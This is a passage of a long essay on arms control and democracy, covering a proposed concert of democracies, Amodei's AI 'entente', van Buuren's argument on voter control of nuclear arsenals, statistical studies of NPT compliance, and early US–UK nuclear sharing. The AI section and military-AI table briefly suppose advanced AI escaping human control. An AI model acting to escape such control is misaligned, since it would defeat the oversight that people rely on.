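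It is hard to see who would impose sanctions on the United States, though, and without sanctions the review could only embarrass it. There is also the moral objection that people normally become liable to attack because of something they are doing or have done, while the target here has so far only led others to expect that it will act. Better evidence makes that expectation more accurate, but the target still has not acted.

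### The case for a concert of democracies

Other writers wanted to make the coalition in step 5 a permanent institution. *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (Ikenberry and Slaughter, 2006), the final report of a bipartisan project on American security strategy, proposed a Concert of Democracies. It also recommended reforming the UN, partly by ending the veto on resolutions that authorise direct action in a crisis. If reform failed, the concert could authorise joint action, including force, by a supermajority vote. Members would promise to hold free elections, protect rights through independent courts, refrain from using force against one another and accept a duty to protect populations from avoidable catastrophe.

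Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay developed the idea in The American Interest's *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007). They wanted a secretariat, a budget and regular summits, and thought about sixty countries would qualify, among them Botswana, India and Peru. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Weapons proliferation, terrorism and epidemics cross borders, so no state can deal with them alone.
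2. The UN often cannot act, because it needs agreement among governments that disagree.
3. A club of great powers would lack legitimacy, because most states and peoples would have no role in setting its rules.
4. Democracies have the power to act and a record of settling their disagreements.
5. Only governments that represent their people can make an international action legitimate.
6. Therefore the established democracies should form an institution for joint action.

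Premise 4 is weaker now than it was in 2007, when Daalder and Lindsay attributed three-quarters of the world's defence spending to the twenty largest democracies. Most of China's military growth came after that. Deudney and Ikenberry, in *Democratic Internationalism*, later found that cooperation among democracies was weak and that power was shifting away from the United States. Past cooperation may also have depended less on democracy than on a common enemy. Stuenkel (2012), in *Towards Democratic Internationalism in a Post Exceptional Era*, argues that the Soviet threat made Atlantic cooperation necessary and that no comparable threat has replaced it. Stuenkel adds that India is extremely reluctant to join a "democratic alliance" and that its ties with Brazil depend on much besides the fact that both hold elections.

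The argument for premise 5 is that the number of governments that support an action is a poor guide to whether it is right. Daalder and Lindsay point out that inaction during a genocide would still be wrong if most states refused to help stop it. They also ask why an unelected ruler should have the same say as an elected one. These are fair points, but denying a country uranium enrichment is rarely like stopping a genocide. Reasonable people disagree about whether to deny enrichment, and a fair procedure matters most for decisions of that kind.

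Premise 5 also disqualifies autocrats from representing their people but provides no other representative. An Egyptian farmer who has little say in Egypt's government would have none in the concert, although its decisions might determine what Egypt could buy. Daalder and Lindsay's complaint about great powers in premise 3 therefore applies to their own proposal, which would exclude about two-thirds of the world's states.

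Ikenberry and Slaughter face a similar difficulty with preventive attacks on states. They would require the Security Council or "another broadly representative multilateral body like NATO" to approve such attacks. Yet Daalder and Lindsay, who admire NATO, acknowledge that much of the world considers its involvement in other regions illegitimate or even threatening.

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane return to the idea of a democratic coalition and reject it. They discuss military intervention to stop atrocities, but the reasoning extends to weapons. They grant that democracies have better information and stronger commitments to human rights than other states. Even so, democratic leaders may disguise national interests as humanitarian ones, sometimes without realising it, and may discount the harm an intervention does to foreigners. Reviews before and after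 the intervention could reduce this danger.

The reviews may improve the coalition's decisions, but by themselves they would not give outsiders such as China and Russia a reason to accept its authority. Both would lose the protection of their vetoes and might see the coalition as a military alliance against them. The members' promise not to attack one another gives them another reason to object, because it exempts the states that intervene from intervention. Buchanan and Keohane fear that excluded powers would refuse practical help, form alliances of their own and cooperate less on trade and climate. They conclude that somewhat better decisions would not be worth these risks.

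James Traub, in a set of replies that The American Interest printed in 2007, similarly expected China and Russia to treat the concert as a hostile act. He doubted that it could succeed without China but was willing to try it. In 2008 Thomas Carothers, a scholar of democracy promotion, objected that democracies' interests diverge too much and that many would see a league as a vehicle for American policy. Charles Kupchan, a political scientist, warned that it would draw a new dividing line just when the West needed help from Moscow and Beijing. Ikenberry and Slaughter replied in *Democracies must work in concert*, published in The Financial Express, that both sides had missed the point and that an exclusive club was not the main need.

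For arms control, Kupchan's objection is the most damaging. Members of a concert could coordinate what they sell and restrain themselves together. But the missiles they most fear belong to states outside the concert, so they would still have to negotiate with those states.

Buchanan and Keohane prefer an arrangement in which a democracy authorises chosen partners in advance to intervene if somebody overthrows it by force. The authority comes from the people whose territory is at stake, and a legitimate government could revoke it. Nuclear safeguards are partly similar because a country agrees to the inspections it will undergo, but a supplier group can refuse to sell without the buyer's consent.

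### The entente proposal for AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea of a democratic coalition to AI in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling the coalition an "entente". Its members would secure the supply of advanced chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share its civilian benefits with countries that supported them. As more countries accepted this offer, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by joining than by competing. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

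In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He also argued that democracies should rule out using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and should treat fully autonomous weapons with great caution.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the 2024 version as a delusion. He mainly argued that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so whoever won the race to build it would lose control of it. He proposed safety standards that each country would adopt in its own interest, and AI tools that stop short of such systems. Supporters of the entente can reply that the race is already under way, and that restraint by democracies alone would give an autocracy the lead. Which side is right depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control and whether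 China would stop if others did, and neither side can yet establish these facts.

The entente also has trouble making a credible commitment. It offers to share the benefits with rivals once they give up competing, but by then it would have lasting military superiority, and rivals could do little to punish it for breaking its word. In the earlier formula, *L* shrinks as the plan succeeds. A government in Beijing that understood this would have reason to keep racing even if it trusted the coalition's present leaders. On the other hand, in Gan's model of a pause, a wide gap in computing power gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. Export controls might therefore make a verified pause easier to sustain, if the follower could be sure of getting something for signing.

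An entente built around the handful of countries that make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them would also find it harder to claim legitimacy than the concert did. It would either exclude democracies such as Botswana and Peru, leaving them outside with the autocracies, or admit them but give them little influence.

Some researchers prefer a joint project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced systems. Its members would ban such work elsewhere. If China joined, it would have less reason to race and could watch the work from inside. But both China and the United States would learn how to build the systems, which is a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off. Chinese citizens would be represented by a government they had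 not elected, and most of the world's governments might still have little say. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, comparative benefit is judged against feasible alternatives, so the joint project has a better claim than the entente only if the rivals could make it work.

### Can voters control a nuclear arsenal?

Both the concert and the entente assume that voters control what democratic governments do. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, argues that voters can never adequately control nuclear weapons. Her definition of democracy is deliberately thin. It requires that citizens can control political decisions, whatever they decide, by electing representatives, organising groups or taking part directly. She also grants, for the sake of argument, that deterrence works and is worth the risk of accidents. The core of the argument is this:

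1. A decision is democratic only if the people who must live with it can control it beforehand or hold the decision-makers to account afterwards.
2. A nuclear war needs only a few people to start it and can run its course in minutes, so citizens cannot withdraw their consent once it begins.
3. The war is likely to destroy the electorate, courts and legislature that would hold leaders to account.
4. Nuclear weapons threaten people in every country, and nearly all of them have no vote in the state that owns the weapons.
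5. Therefore no state can bring nuclear weapons fully under democratic control.

Much of what looks undemocratic about present arsenals is not part of this core, because governments could choose otherwise. In every nuclear-armed state for which information exists, the executive alone decides on use. The usual justification is that a leader may have only minutes to retaliate before incoming missiles land. The decision to strike first can allow more time. Van Buuren cites a 1985 American estimate that a Soviet attack on Europe would leave two or three days to decide, enough time to consult some legislators. Retaliation can also wait if submarines and someone with the authority to command them survive the attack. India plans for this kind of delayed retaliation.

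The need for speed comes partly from the democratic principle that an elected leader should give the order. That leader may be dead within minutes, so the state gives that leader alone the power to decide at once. The alternative is to delegate the decision to people whom nobody elected. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister for use after an attack, and voters cannot know what orders they contain.

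Deterrence also makes elections less informative. A candidate who would never launch must sound like one who would, because admitting this would weaken the threat. Citizens who want a deterrent but not a war therefore can't tell which candidate agrees with them. Secrecy then hinders any later judgement. Van Buuren cites an average of 57 years before the United States declassifies a nuclear document. Openness makes democracies easier to inspect, but they are much less open about nuclear weapons. A government could relax much of this secrecy if it believed that an arsenal deters attack merely by existing.

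Premises 2 to 4 describe the weapons themselves, so they would still hold if strategy changed. On premise 4, philosophers disagree about whether a democracy should include everyone its decisions affect or only those it coerces. Van Buuren thinks nuclear threats both affect and coerce whole populations, because they make some political choices dangerous for them. Van Buuren also notes in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that even if every American and Russian could vote on a nuclear war, only about 6% of humanity would have a say.

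Defenders of democratic arsenals have several possible replies. One is that nuclear weapons have protected democracies from conquest, so a democracy may need to limit voters' control in order to survive. Van Buuren herself counts the survival of the people as a democratic duty. Defenders can make this reply without disputing her conclusion, because they argue only that a democracy may rationally accept the loss of control.

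Premise 3 also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Attacking a nuclear-armed enemy risks national destruction, but attacking a country without nuclear protection may leave the attacker's institutions intact. Harry Truman faced American voters three years after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the Japanese survivors could not vote in that election. In such cases, the argument depends on premise 4.

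Premise 4 may apply too broadly. Coal-burning power stations and central banks affect people abroad, and a large conventional army coerces its neighbours. If all of these are undemocratic, nuclear weapons differ from them only in degree, though the difference is enormous and van Buuren doesn't claim that the limits are unique to nuclear weapons. The premise also fails to show that one democracy should disarm alone, because if its rivals kept their arsenals, foreigners would have no more control over nuclear war than before.

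The argument undermines the claim that elections make an arsenal accountable to the people it threatens. This weakens the case that democracies can be trusted with such weapons, but not the more modest case that they are the least bad holders available. The argument does not support autocratic holders, whose citizens have even less control.

### Why early nuclear thinkers looked beyond the state

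If everyone on earth deserves a say, the obvious remedy is global control. Many people reached that conclusion soon after 1945 out of concern for safety rather than voting rights. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, calls their view nuclear one-worldism. They believed that nuclear weapons had changed humanity's relationship with nature so deeply that separate states could no longer provide security, and that survival required an equally deep change in world politics.

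According to Deudney, this thinking dominated the debate from 1945 until about 1960, the period that began with the Baruch Plan. Many people expected a nuclear war unless governments quickly changed the world order. They believed this before the superpowers had built large arsenals and before anyone understood the ecological effects of a general nuclear war.

The war did not come, and a "reform" school of thought gained influence. It favored keeping the system of independent states and relying on deterrence and arms control. Deudney also describes a "repair" school, influential in nuclear-armed governments, which treats nuclear weapons as one more military innovation that states should be ready to use. One-worldism revived in the 1980s, when scientists described the climatic effects of nuclear war and governments worried that terrorists might get nuclear weapons.

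The early one-worlders were wrong about how soon war would come without a new order. But they may have been right that states cannot reliably protect people from nuclear attack, since a long period without one could result from luck as well as from deterrence. Some of them wanted a world government, while others feared it would become a despotism that nobody could check. Buchanan and Keohane's doubts about world democracy strengthen that fear, because a world authority would have great power and no established public to restrain it.

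### What carries over to military AI

Military AI ranges from software that sorts intelligence reports to drones that choose their own targets, so van Buuren's premises apply to only some systems.

| Obstacle to democratic control | Nuclear weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes for some retaliatory launches, days for many first strikes | Varies; designers can add pauses for human judgement, but rivals may gain by removing them |
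| Number of people needed | A handful | Few, if machines replace soldiers as well as their weapons |
| Destruction of the electorate | Likely in a large war | Unlikely with most weapons; possible if people lose control of a far more capable system |
| Secrecy | Partly a choice of strategy | Probably worse, because published details of software may help a rival copy or defeat it |
| People abroad without a vote | Everyone | People within reach of the weapons; everyone, if control of such a system fails |

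The closest parallel between nuclear weapons and autonomous armies is how few people are needed to use them. Conventional war depends on soldiers, factory workers and taxpayers, who can dodge a draft, strike or lose heart. Van Buuren treats this as a form of democratic control. Nuclear weapons aren't subject to it because so few people are needed to fire them. An autonomous army might not be either, and it could be used without destroying cities. In a 2026 essay, Amodei raises the same worry, that a few people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The danger Trager described to a government's own population has no real nuclear equivalent, because missiles can't be used to police a city.

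The argument from destruction carries over least, because a legislature can investigate a drone strike and dismiss the minister responsible, provided it learns what happened. One-worldism is similarly limited. A malfunctioning targeting system does not require a new world order, but an AI that nobody could control might, and the urgency some people feel about it resembles that of 1945.

Since many of these features depend on design, voters can do more about them than about nuclear weapons. A parliament could ban certain uses at home, require several officials to approve an autonomous operation, and require records for later inquiry. Foreign governments would still need some way to check that the software followed those rules.

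## Statistical studies and experiments on whether democracies keep their word

Political scientists have studied UN votes, the list of countries that tried to build a nuclear bomb, and the history of threats and alliances to find out whether elected governments keep their promises more often than others do. They have also run experiments on officials and voters. Most of the statistical studies use regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. It cannot control for unmeasured factors, such as how badly a government secretly wanted a weapon.

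### What democracies vote for

In 2025 Tobias Risse published the first global statistical study of how a state's level of democracy relates to its support for arms control. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* reports that Risse analysed votes in the UN General Assembly from 1994 to 2016. More democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons, whoever proposed them. Risse found no overall link between democracy and support for nuclear measures, but democracies favoured those that other democracies co-sponsored over those from non-democracies. Risse's explanation is that democratic institutions encourage cooperation on conventional arms but only selective trust in nuclear talks.

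To score the votes, Risse and a student assistant read 1,178 resolutions and judged whether each one strengthened or weakened arms control. If a resolution clearly strengthened it, a yes vote scores 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no vote 0. The order is reversed for resolutions that clearly weakened it, and mixed texts have separate rules. The resolutions are not binding, so critics call such votes cheap talk. Risse replies that governments show their real preferences more freely when a vote has no serious consequences.

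The scoring also reflects one view of what arms control is for. The only resolutions that Risse classed as clearly weakening arms control concern transfers of dual-use technology. A developing country that votes for easier access to such technology therefore scores as an opponent of arms control, even if its real complaint is that a supplier group excluded it. These resolutions make up 0.3% of the total, so they barely affect the averages.

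More importantly, almost every country votes yes. About 92% of votes count as supportive, and the average score is 0.939. The United States has the lowest score of any country, 0.808. It averaged 0.742 under George W. Bush and 0.843 under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, a difference about three times as large as the gap between the average European and the average Middle Eastern state. A finding about democracies in general is therefore a poor guide to the policy of the United States, the democracy with the most influence over nuclear rules, and especially to its policy after the next election.

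The effect of democratic co-sponsors may not be about trust either. Democracies probably write different resolutions than Iran or Egypt would. An ally protected by American nuclear weapons might vote against a deadline for nuclear disarmament whoever proposed it. To separate the effect of the sponsor from that of the content, a researcher would have to present the same text under different sponsors' names, which is possible in an experiment but not with UN records.

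### Democracies that want the bomb stay outside the treaty

A state that wants nuclear weapons can refuse to join the NPT, or it can join and cheat. Fuhrmann and Berejikian (2012), in *Disaggregating Noncompliance*, call the first course abstention and the second predation. They studied all countries with active nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2004 and found that states whose leaders faced stronger constraints at home were less likely to choose predation, even after controlling for their motives for seeking the bomb.

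Constraints on the executive made a difference, but electoral mandates did not. Leaders therefore seem to be deterred from a false signature by a legislature or court that can obstruct them, rather than by their need to win votes. A president who needs money from parliament and silence from many officials would presumably find it harder to run a secret programme that breaches a treaty parliament had approved.

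The known cases fit the pattern. India and Israel developed nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea and Taiwan all pursued weapons or the capacity to make them while members, and none was a democracy at the time.

An example with invented numbers shows what we can learn from a state's signature. Suppose there are 100 democracies and 100 autocracies, and ten of each want the bomb. All the states that don't want it sign, and so do two of the democracies and seven of the autocracies that want it.

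| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| States that want the bomb | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| States that sign | 92 | 97 |
| Signatories that want the bomb | 2 | 7 |
| Share of signatories that want the bomb | 2.2% | 7.2% |

Suppose that democracies and autocracies are equally likely to want the bomb, and that an observer should put the chance at 10% before any state signs a treaty against it. In this example, a signature lowers the chance to about 2% for a democracy but only to about 7% for an autocracy. A democracy's signature is more informative because democracies that want the bomb are more likely to refuse to sign than autocracies that want it. This gives inspectors some help in deciding where to look, but it helps neighbouring states less. For example, India refused to sign a treaty that it did not intend to keep, and its refusal did not make Pakistan any safer.

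*State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, a 2013 working paper by Kaplow, counts only 16 states with active weapons programmes since 1968, leaving aside the five recognised nuclear powers. Nine of the 16 belonged to the NPT at some point during their programmes. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two states could change the result. Superpower pressure may also explain some of the false signatures. Kaplow notes that Washington and Moscow pressed their client states to join in the treaty's early years. South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, and they may have signed for that reason rather than because nobody at home could stop their leaders from cheating.

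### Rule by one person

Fuhrmann and Berejikian explain what states do once they want the bomb, not whether democracies are less likely to want it. On that question, earlier studies repeatedly found that the type of government made little or no difference. Way and Weeks (2014), in *Making It Personal*, thought those studies had made the wrong comparison. They separated personalist dictatorships, where power rests with one leader, from autocracies run by a party or a group of officers. They found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. They argue that personalist leaders see the bomb as a way to secure their own rule and have fewer people who can object.

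An average for all autocracies can hide differences between types of autocracy. For example, if 10% of personalist regimes and 2% of other autocracies sought nuclear weapons, and a quarter of autocracies were personalist, the overall autocratic rate would be 4%. If 4% of democracies also sought them, a study comparing the two groups would find no difference. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, reports that personalist regimes made up 23% of autocracies in 1988 and 40% in 2010. At the same hypothetical rates, that shift alone would raise the autocratic average from about 4% to about 5%.

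The weak point is the label "personal rule", because researchers have to judge from outside who really makes the decisions in a closed government. A leader who feels threatened may also respond by both concentrating power and seeking nuclear weapons. If so, the threat would explain some of what Way and Weeks attribute to personal rule.

However, research on other treaties supports the same conclusion. In *Can you trust a dictator*, Chyzh (2014) used a finer classification of autocracies to examine which governments sign international agreements and comply with them. Chyzh concludes that the constraints that make a promise believable may not be unique to democracies. Among autocracies, only "bossism", in which one person dominates the ruling party, seemed to lack them.

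This is a problem for a concert of democracies that admits members because they hold free elections. If constraints on leaders are what make states keep their word, an elected president who has escaped those constraints is a worse risk than the membership rules suggest, and a committee of unelected officials may be a better one. Elections and constraints usually go together, so democracy is still a useful rough indicator, but outsiders could try to measure the constraints directly.

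### Has the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons?

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty may deserve less credit than its record suggests, because states choose whether to join, a problem statisticians call selection. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, notes that in fifty years only North Korea withdrew and that no country managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But if the states that join are mostly ones that never wanted the bomb, they would have complied without a treaty.

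Suppose 100 states are content without nuclear weapons and never seek them, while another 40 are tempted. All the contented states join the treaty, along with ten of the tempted ones. Half of the tempted states will seek the bomb whether or not they join, so the treaty has no effect.

| | States | Seek the bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 110 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Non-members | 30 | 15 | 50% |

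Membership appears to cut the risk by about 45 percentage points, though it has changed no state's behaviour. If the treaty instead dissuaded three of the five members that would have cheated, the share of members that cheat would drop to 1.8%, and the apparent benefit would grow only to about 48 points. A researcher using the comparison in the table could therefore barely tell a treaty that had no effect from one that prevented three nuclear programmes.

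The right comparison is between the ten states inside the treaty that are tempted to seek the bomb and the thirty tempted states outside it. In this example, half of each group seeks the bomb if the treaty has no effect. If the treaty works, 20% of the tempted states inside it seek the bomb, compared with 50% of those outside. This comparison is hard to make with real states because governments don't announce that they are tempted.

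Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* They used each state's record of joining treaties to estimate its underlying willingness to commit itself, then compared states with similar willingness inside and outside the NPT. States that had ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They suggest that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing and gives states more to lose by cheating, and that domestic politics also helps to keep governments in compliance.

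Their method works only if a state's general willingness to join treaties is a good guide to whether it wants a bomb. India belongs to both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions but has always refused to join the NPT. The estimates make a state like that look cooperative, although it behaves differently on nuclear weapons. Other researchers have reached different answers. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* refers to 13 quantitative studies with varied results and examines whether the effect can be identified statistically at all.

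Nearly every state now belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so researchers have few non-members to compare with members, and those few are unusual countries with unusual enemies. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result makes it more likely that the NPT restrains some states, but I would not rely much on the exact size of the effect they estimate.

### How violations by some states affect the rest

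The NPT may also work through states' expectations of each other. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 1962 on what terms they would give up nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that answered said they would do so only if their neighbours did. In Kaplow's theory, which builds on this kind of reciprocity, complying is worthwhile for a member only if enough others comply. A state with no serious enemies may tolerate many violators, while a threatened one may tolerate almost none. When inspectors expose a violation, every member lowers its estimate of how many others are complying, and those that tolerate the fewest violators may start to cheat as well.

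Kaplow tests this on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. Each observation is one country in one year, and the fuller models include 4,774 observations. The outcome is whether the country had a nuclear weapons programme that year. Kaplow measures the treaty's track record as the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. Each one-violator increase in that measure multiplies the odds of a programme by about 1.9, which would raise a 1% chance to nearly 2%.

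The track record has no significant effect until about a quarter of members accept full inspections. This makes sense, because a decade without reported cheating is reassuring only if inspectors would have caught any. The result also means that inspectors who expose one cheat may persuade other states that the bargain is failing, a drawback of good verification that the formal models of two rivals leave out.

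Some of the history fits the theory. In the early 1990s South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal, Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Kaplow notes that no new country started a programme in that decade. When Japan reviewed its options in 1994–95, it decided against nuclear weapons partly because acquiring them would damage the treaty. In *Compliance*, a chapter of a later book, Kaplow (2022) again uses Japan's deliberations to support the theory.

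But the Cold War also ended in those years, which gave many states less reason to want a bomb whatever the treaty's record. That record is the same for every country in a given year, so Kaplow has 43 years of variation rather than thousands of independent tests. The measure also counts violations from dates when governments often did not yet know about them. It counts Syria as a violator from 2001, although the programme came to light only with Israel's air strike in 2007. States could not have reacted to a violation they had not discovered. And since the measure seems to count every violator, a country that starts a programme worsens the record that is supposed to explain its decision.

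Kaplow's theory, if correct, is also a problem for Fuhrmann and Lupu's study. They use non-members to estimate what members would have done without the treaty. If one state's restraint makes its neighbours more restrained, the treaty restrains non-members too, and the comparison will understate the treaty's effect.

### Threats and alliances

Arms control promises are rare, so researchers have also looked at other promises that democracies make. One influential theory holds that democratic leaders lose votes if they threaten another country and then back down, and that foreign governments, knowing this, should take their threats seriously. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the usual datasets contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Using a dataset of 210 demands backed by the threat of force between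 1918 and 2001, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

The success rate of threats is only an indirect measure of whether governments believe them. A government may believe a threat and still prefer to fight, and democracies may issue threats mainly in hard cases, after milder pressure has failed. Downes and Sechser removed much of the support for the theory, but they did not prove that rivals disbelieve democracies' threats.

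Studies of alliances contradict one another. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) studied whether states honoured their alliance treaties in wars between 1816 and 1944, and found democracies less likely to violate them. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found democracies less reliable when an ally went to war. They argued that majorities shift, so a government may inherit a promise that its own supporters never wanted. The disagreement stems partly from how studies determine what an ally had promised. A state that stays out of a war may be breaking a defence pact, or its treaty may cover a different enemy.

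Selection affects this evidence as well. Attackers prefer victims whose allies look likely to stay out of the war, so wars tend to test the weakest alliances, while the strongest deter attack and are missing from the data. In *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, Digiuseppe and Poast (2016) study military spending instead of wars. They argue that states with democratic allies can safely spend less on their own forces because they expect those allies to help. Spending is better evidence of what a state expects from its allies than speeches are, but a rich ally with a large army would make it attractive to spend less whatever that ally's political system.

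Arms control treaties mostly require a government to refrain from doing something, while alliances require it to act. Shifting majorities might therefore do less harm to arms control treaties than to alliances, unless one official can end the treaty alone, as American presidents have done.

### Experiments on officials and voters

Experiments deal with selection by randomly assigning what each participant sees. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes an experiment designed for 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, some democratic and some autocratic. The officials would consider hypothetical treaties that vary in subject, values, enforcement and the compliance of other democracies and autocracies. Their answers would show how much each feature affects their preference for complying.

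The researchers' abstract contains predictions, not results. They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies, especially with treaties about social and political reform, and expect the gap to narrow on technical matters. Nuclear accounting seems closer to a technical matter. The researchers can randomly assign a treaty's features but not an official's country. Two thousand people therefore provide good evidence about which treaties officials prefer, but the comparison between democracy and autocracy still depends on ten countries that differ in many other ways. Officials in an autocracy may also hesitate to tell a researcher that they would break the rules.

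Ordinary citizens in democracies seem to share the selective trust that Risse sees in UN votes. Democracy Without Borders' *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance*, Schmid's summary of a May 2026 policy brief, reports that these citizens are more willing to cooperate with other democracies. When an agreement runs into trouble, they also forgive a democratic partner more readily than an autocratic one for the same behaviour. An autocratic rival therefore has reason to doubt that full compliance would protect it, since voters who expect the worst of Russia or China may see violations where there are none.

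However, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf find that people know little about today's complicated arms control and rely on simple rules of thumb, according to Peace Research Center Prague. Experts and politicians can therefore sway their views. This may help explain why Fuhrmann and Berejikian found no effect of electoral mandates, because a leader who can shape what voters think of a treaty has less to fear from them.

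Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), based partly on survey experiments with Americans, that hawks can ratify arms control more easily than doves. When a hawkish president endorses a treaty, sceptics can infer that it is probably safe, since such a president would have rejected a weak one. A dove's endorsement is less informative because a dove might accept a weak treaty too. Doves must therefore win over sceptics with concessions, which are the premium in the title. In 2010, for example, Obama's administration promised roughly $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex while it sought the Senate's approval for New START.

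Survey respondents judge an imaginary treaty without pressure from lobbyists or party leaders and without having to pay for it, so it is uncertain how large the hawk's advantage would be in a real Senate. Hawks may also propose fewer treaties, in which case their advantage in winning ratification would not produce more agreements. And a foreign government that deals with a dove may find that American ratification requires more American spending on the weapons it hoped to limit, as Senator Symington complained in 1972.

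The Senate's composition limits any president's arms control policy. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021 to find which combinations of conditions accompany support or rejection. The strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War. With so few cases, the method cannot measure how much each condition contributed, but the result, like those of the experiments, indicates that a small group of senators can make a treaty politically difficult or impossible.

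### Why the results on democracy differ

Kaplow's regression found that among NPT members, each step towards democracy on a 21-point scale is associated with about 42% lower odds of a weapons programme. Many other studies found no effect of regime type. The two results are compatible if democracies seek nuclear weapons about as often as other states but seldom do so as members of the treaty. Kaplow's data leave out states outside the treaty, where Fuhrmann and Berejikian would expect to find the democracies that want the bomb. In a sample without India and Israel, the remaining democracies will look very restrained.

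The findings on threats and alliances are harder to reconcile with the idea that democracies are generally better at keeping their word. They concern promises to use force, often after the government that made the promise has left office. Fuhrmann and Berejikian study whether a government that already wants a weapon will sign a promise not to build one. A state that signs honestly could still become unreliable ten years later, after two elections.

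None of the nuclear datasets records that second kind of failure, open withdrawal. Kaplow counts a state as a violator if it seeks nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT, and Fuhrmann and Berejikian count cheating on the same treaty, so neither count includes the US withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Iran deal. The statistics therefore show democracies doing better on secret cheating, where inspectors can help, but don't measure open withdrawal, which is what other governments most often hold against Washington. *Governing Insecurity*, a Berkeley dissertation, adds a dataset on the design of arms control agreements, including sunset clauses, which set an end date. A treaty with an end date places fewer demands on future governments, and researchers could use such data to test whether democracies keep short commitments better than open-ended ones.

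## Case studies of democracies that distrusted each other: nuclear sharing and the 2026 AI cut-off

When the United States stopped sharing nuclear knowledge with Britain in 1946, the British thought Washington had broken its word. But the United States hadn't violated a treaty or withdrawn from one, so none of the datasets on compliance include the episode. A case history can use memos from such a dispute to show where the two sides began to interpret a promise differently, but it can't establish how often allies behave this way. The United States is also the dominant partner in all the cases below, so they may reveal more about American politics than about democracies in general.

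### Britain's veto over the bomb

British research was ahead at first. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, when most physicists had assumed tons. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint effort in October 1941, but Winston Churchill took two months to reply and the programmes stayed separate. By 1943 the American project was much larger, and Britain was asking to join it.

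The terms are in the US and UK governments' *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August and kept secret:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information to third parties except by mutual consent.
- The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.
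- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes.

Scientists working on the same part of the project could share all their information with each other. They could share information about the design and operation of large plants only if the committee approved it case by case. Britain therefore got a say over the use of the weapon but limited access to the knowledge needed to make it.

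Britain used its consent right once, on 4 July 1945, when its representative, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, agreed in the committee to the use of the bomb against Japan. No lock or second key enforced this right, so the American crews who held the bombs could have flown without British approval. The right had force only because the two governments needed each other during the war.

The ban on informing third parties without mutual consent also restricted what Britain could share with its other allies, including France. In 1944 the Americans learned that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France in exchange for the use of French reactor patents. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain satisfied them by breaking its promise.

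### How a promise of full cooperation lapsed

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on the bomb project, code-named "Tube Alloys", would continue after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, unless both governments ended it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so the secretary of war had to ask London for a photocopy. The American original turned up years later among a naval aide's papers, apparently because someone had thought "Tube Alloys" was a kind of ship's equipment.

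In November 1945, Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a new statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo by Arneson, is about the quarrel over that phrase. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to information for its new reactors because it had given up its own wartime work to help the joint project. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build a plutonium plant.

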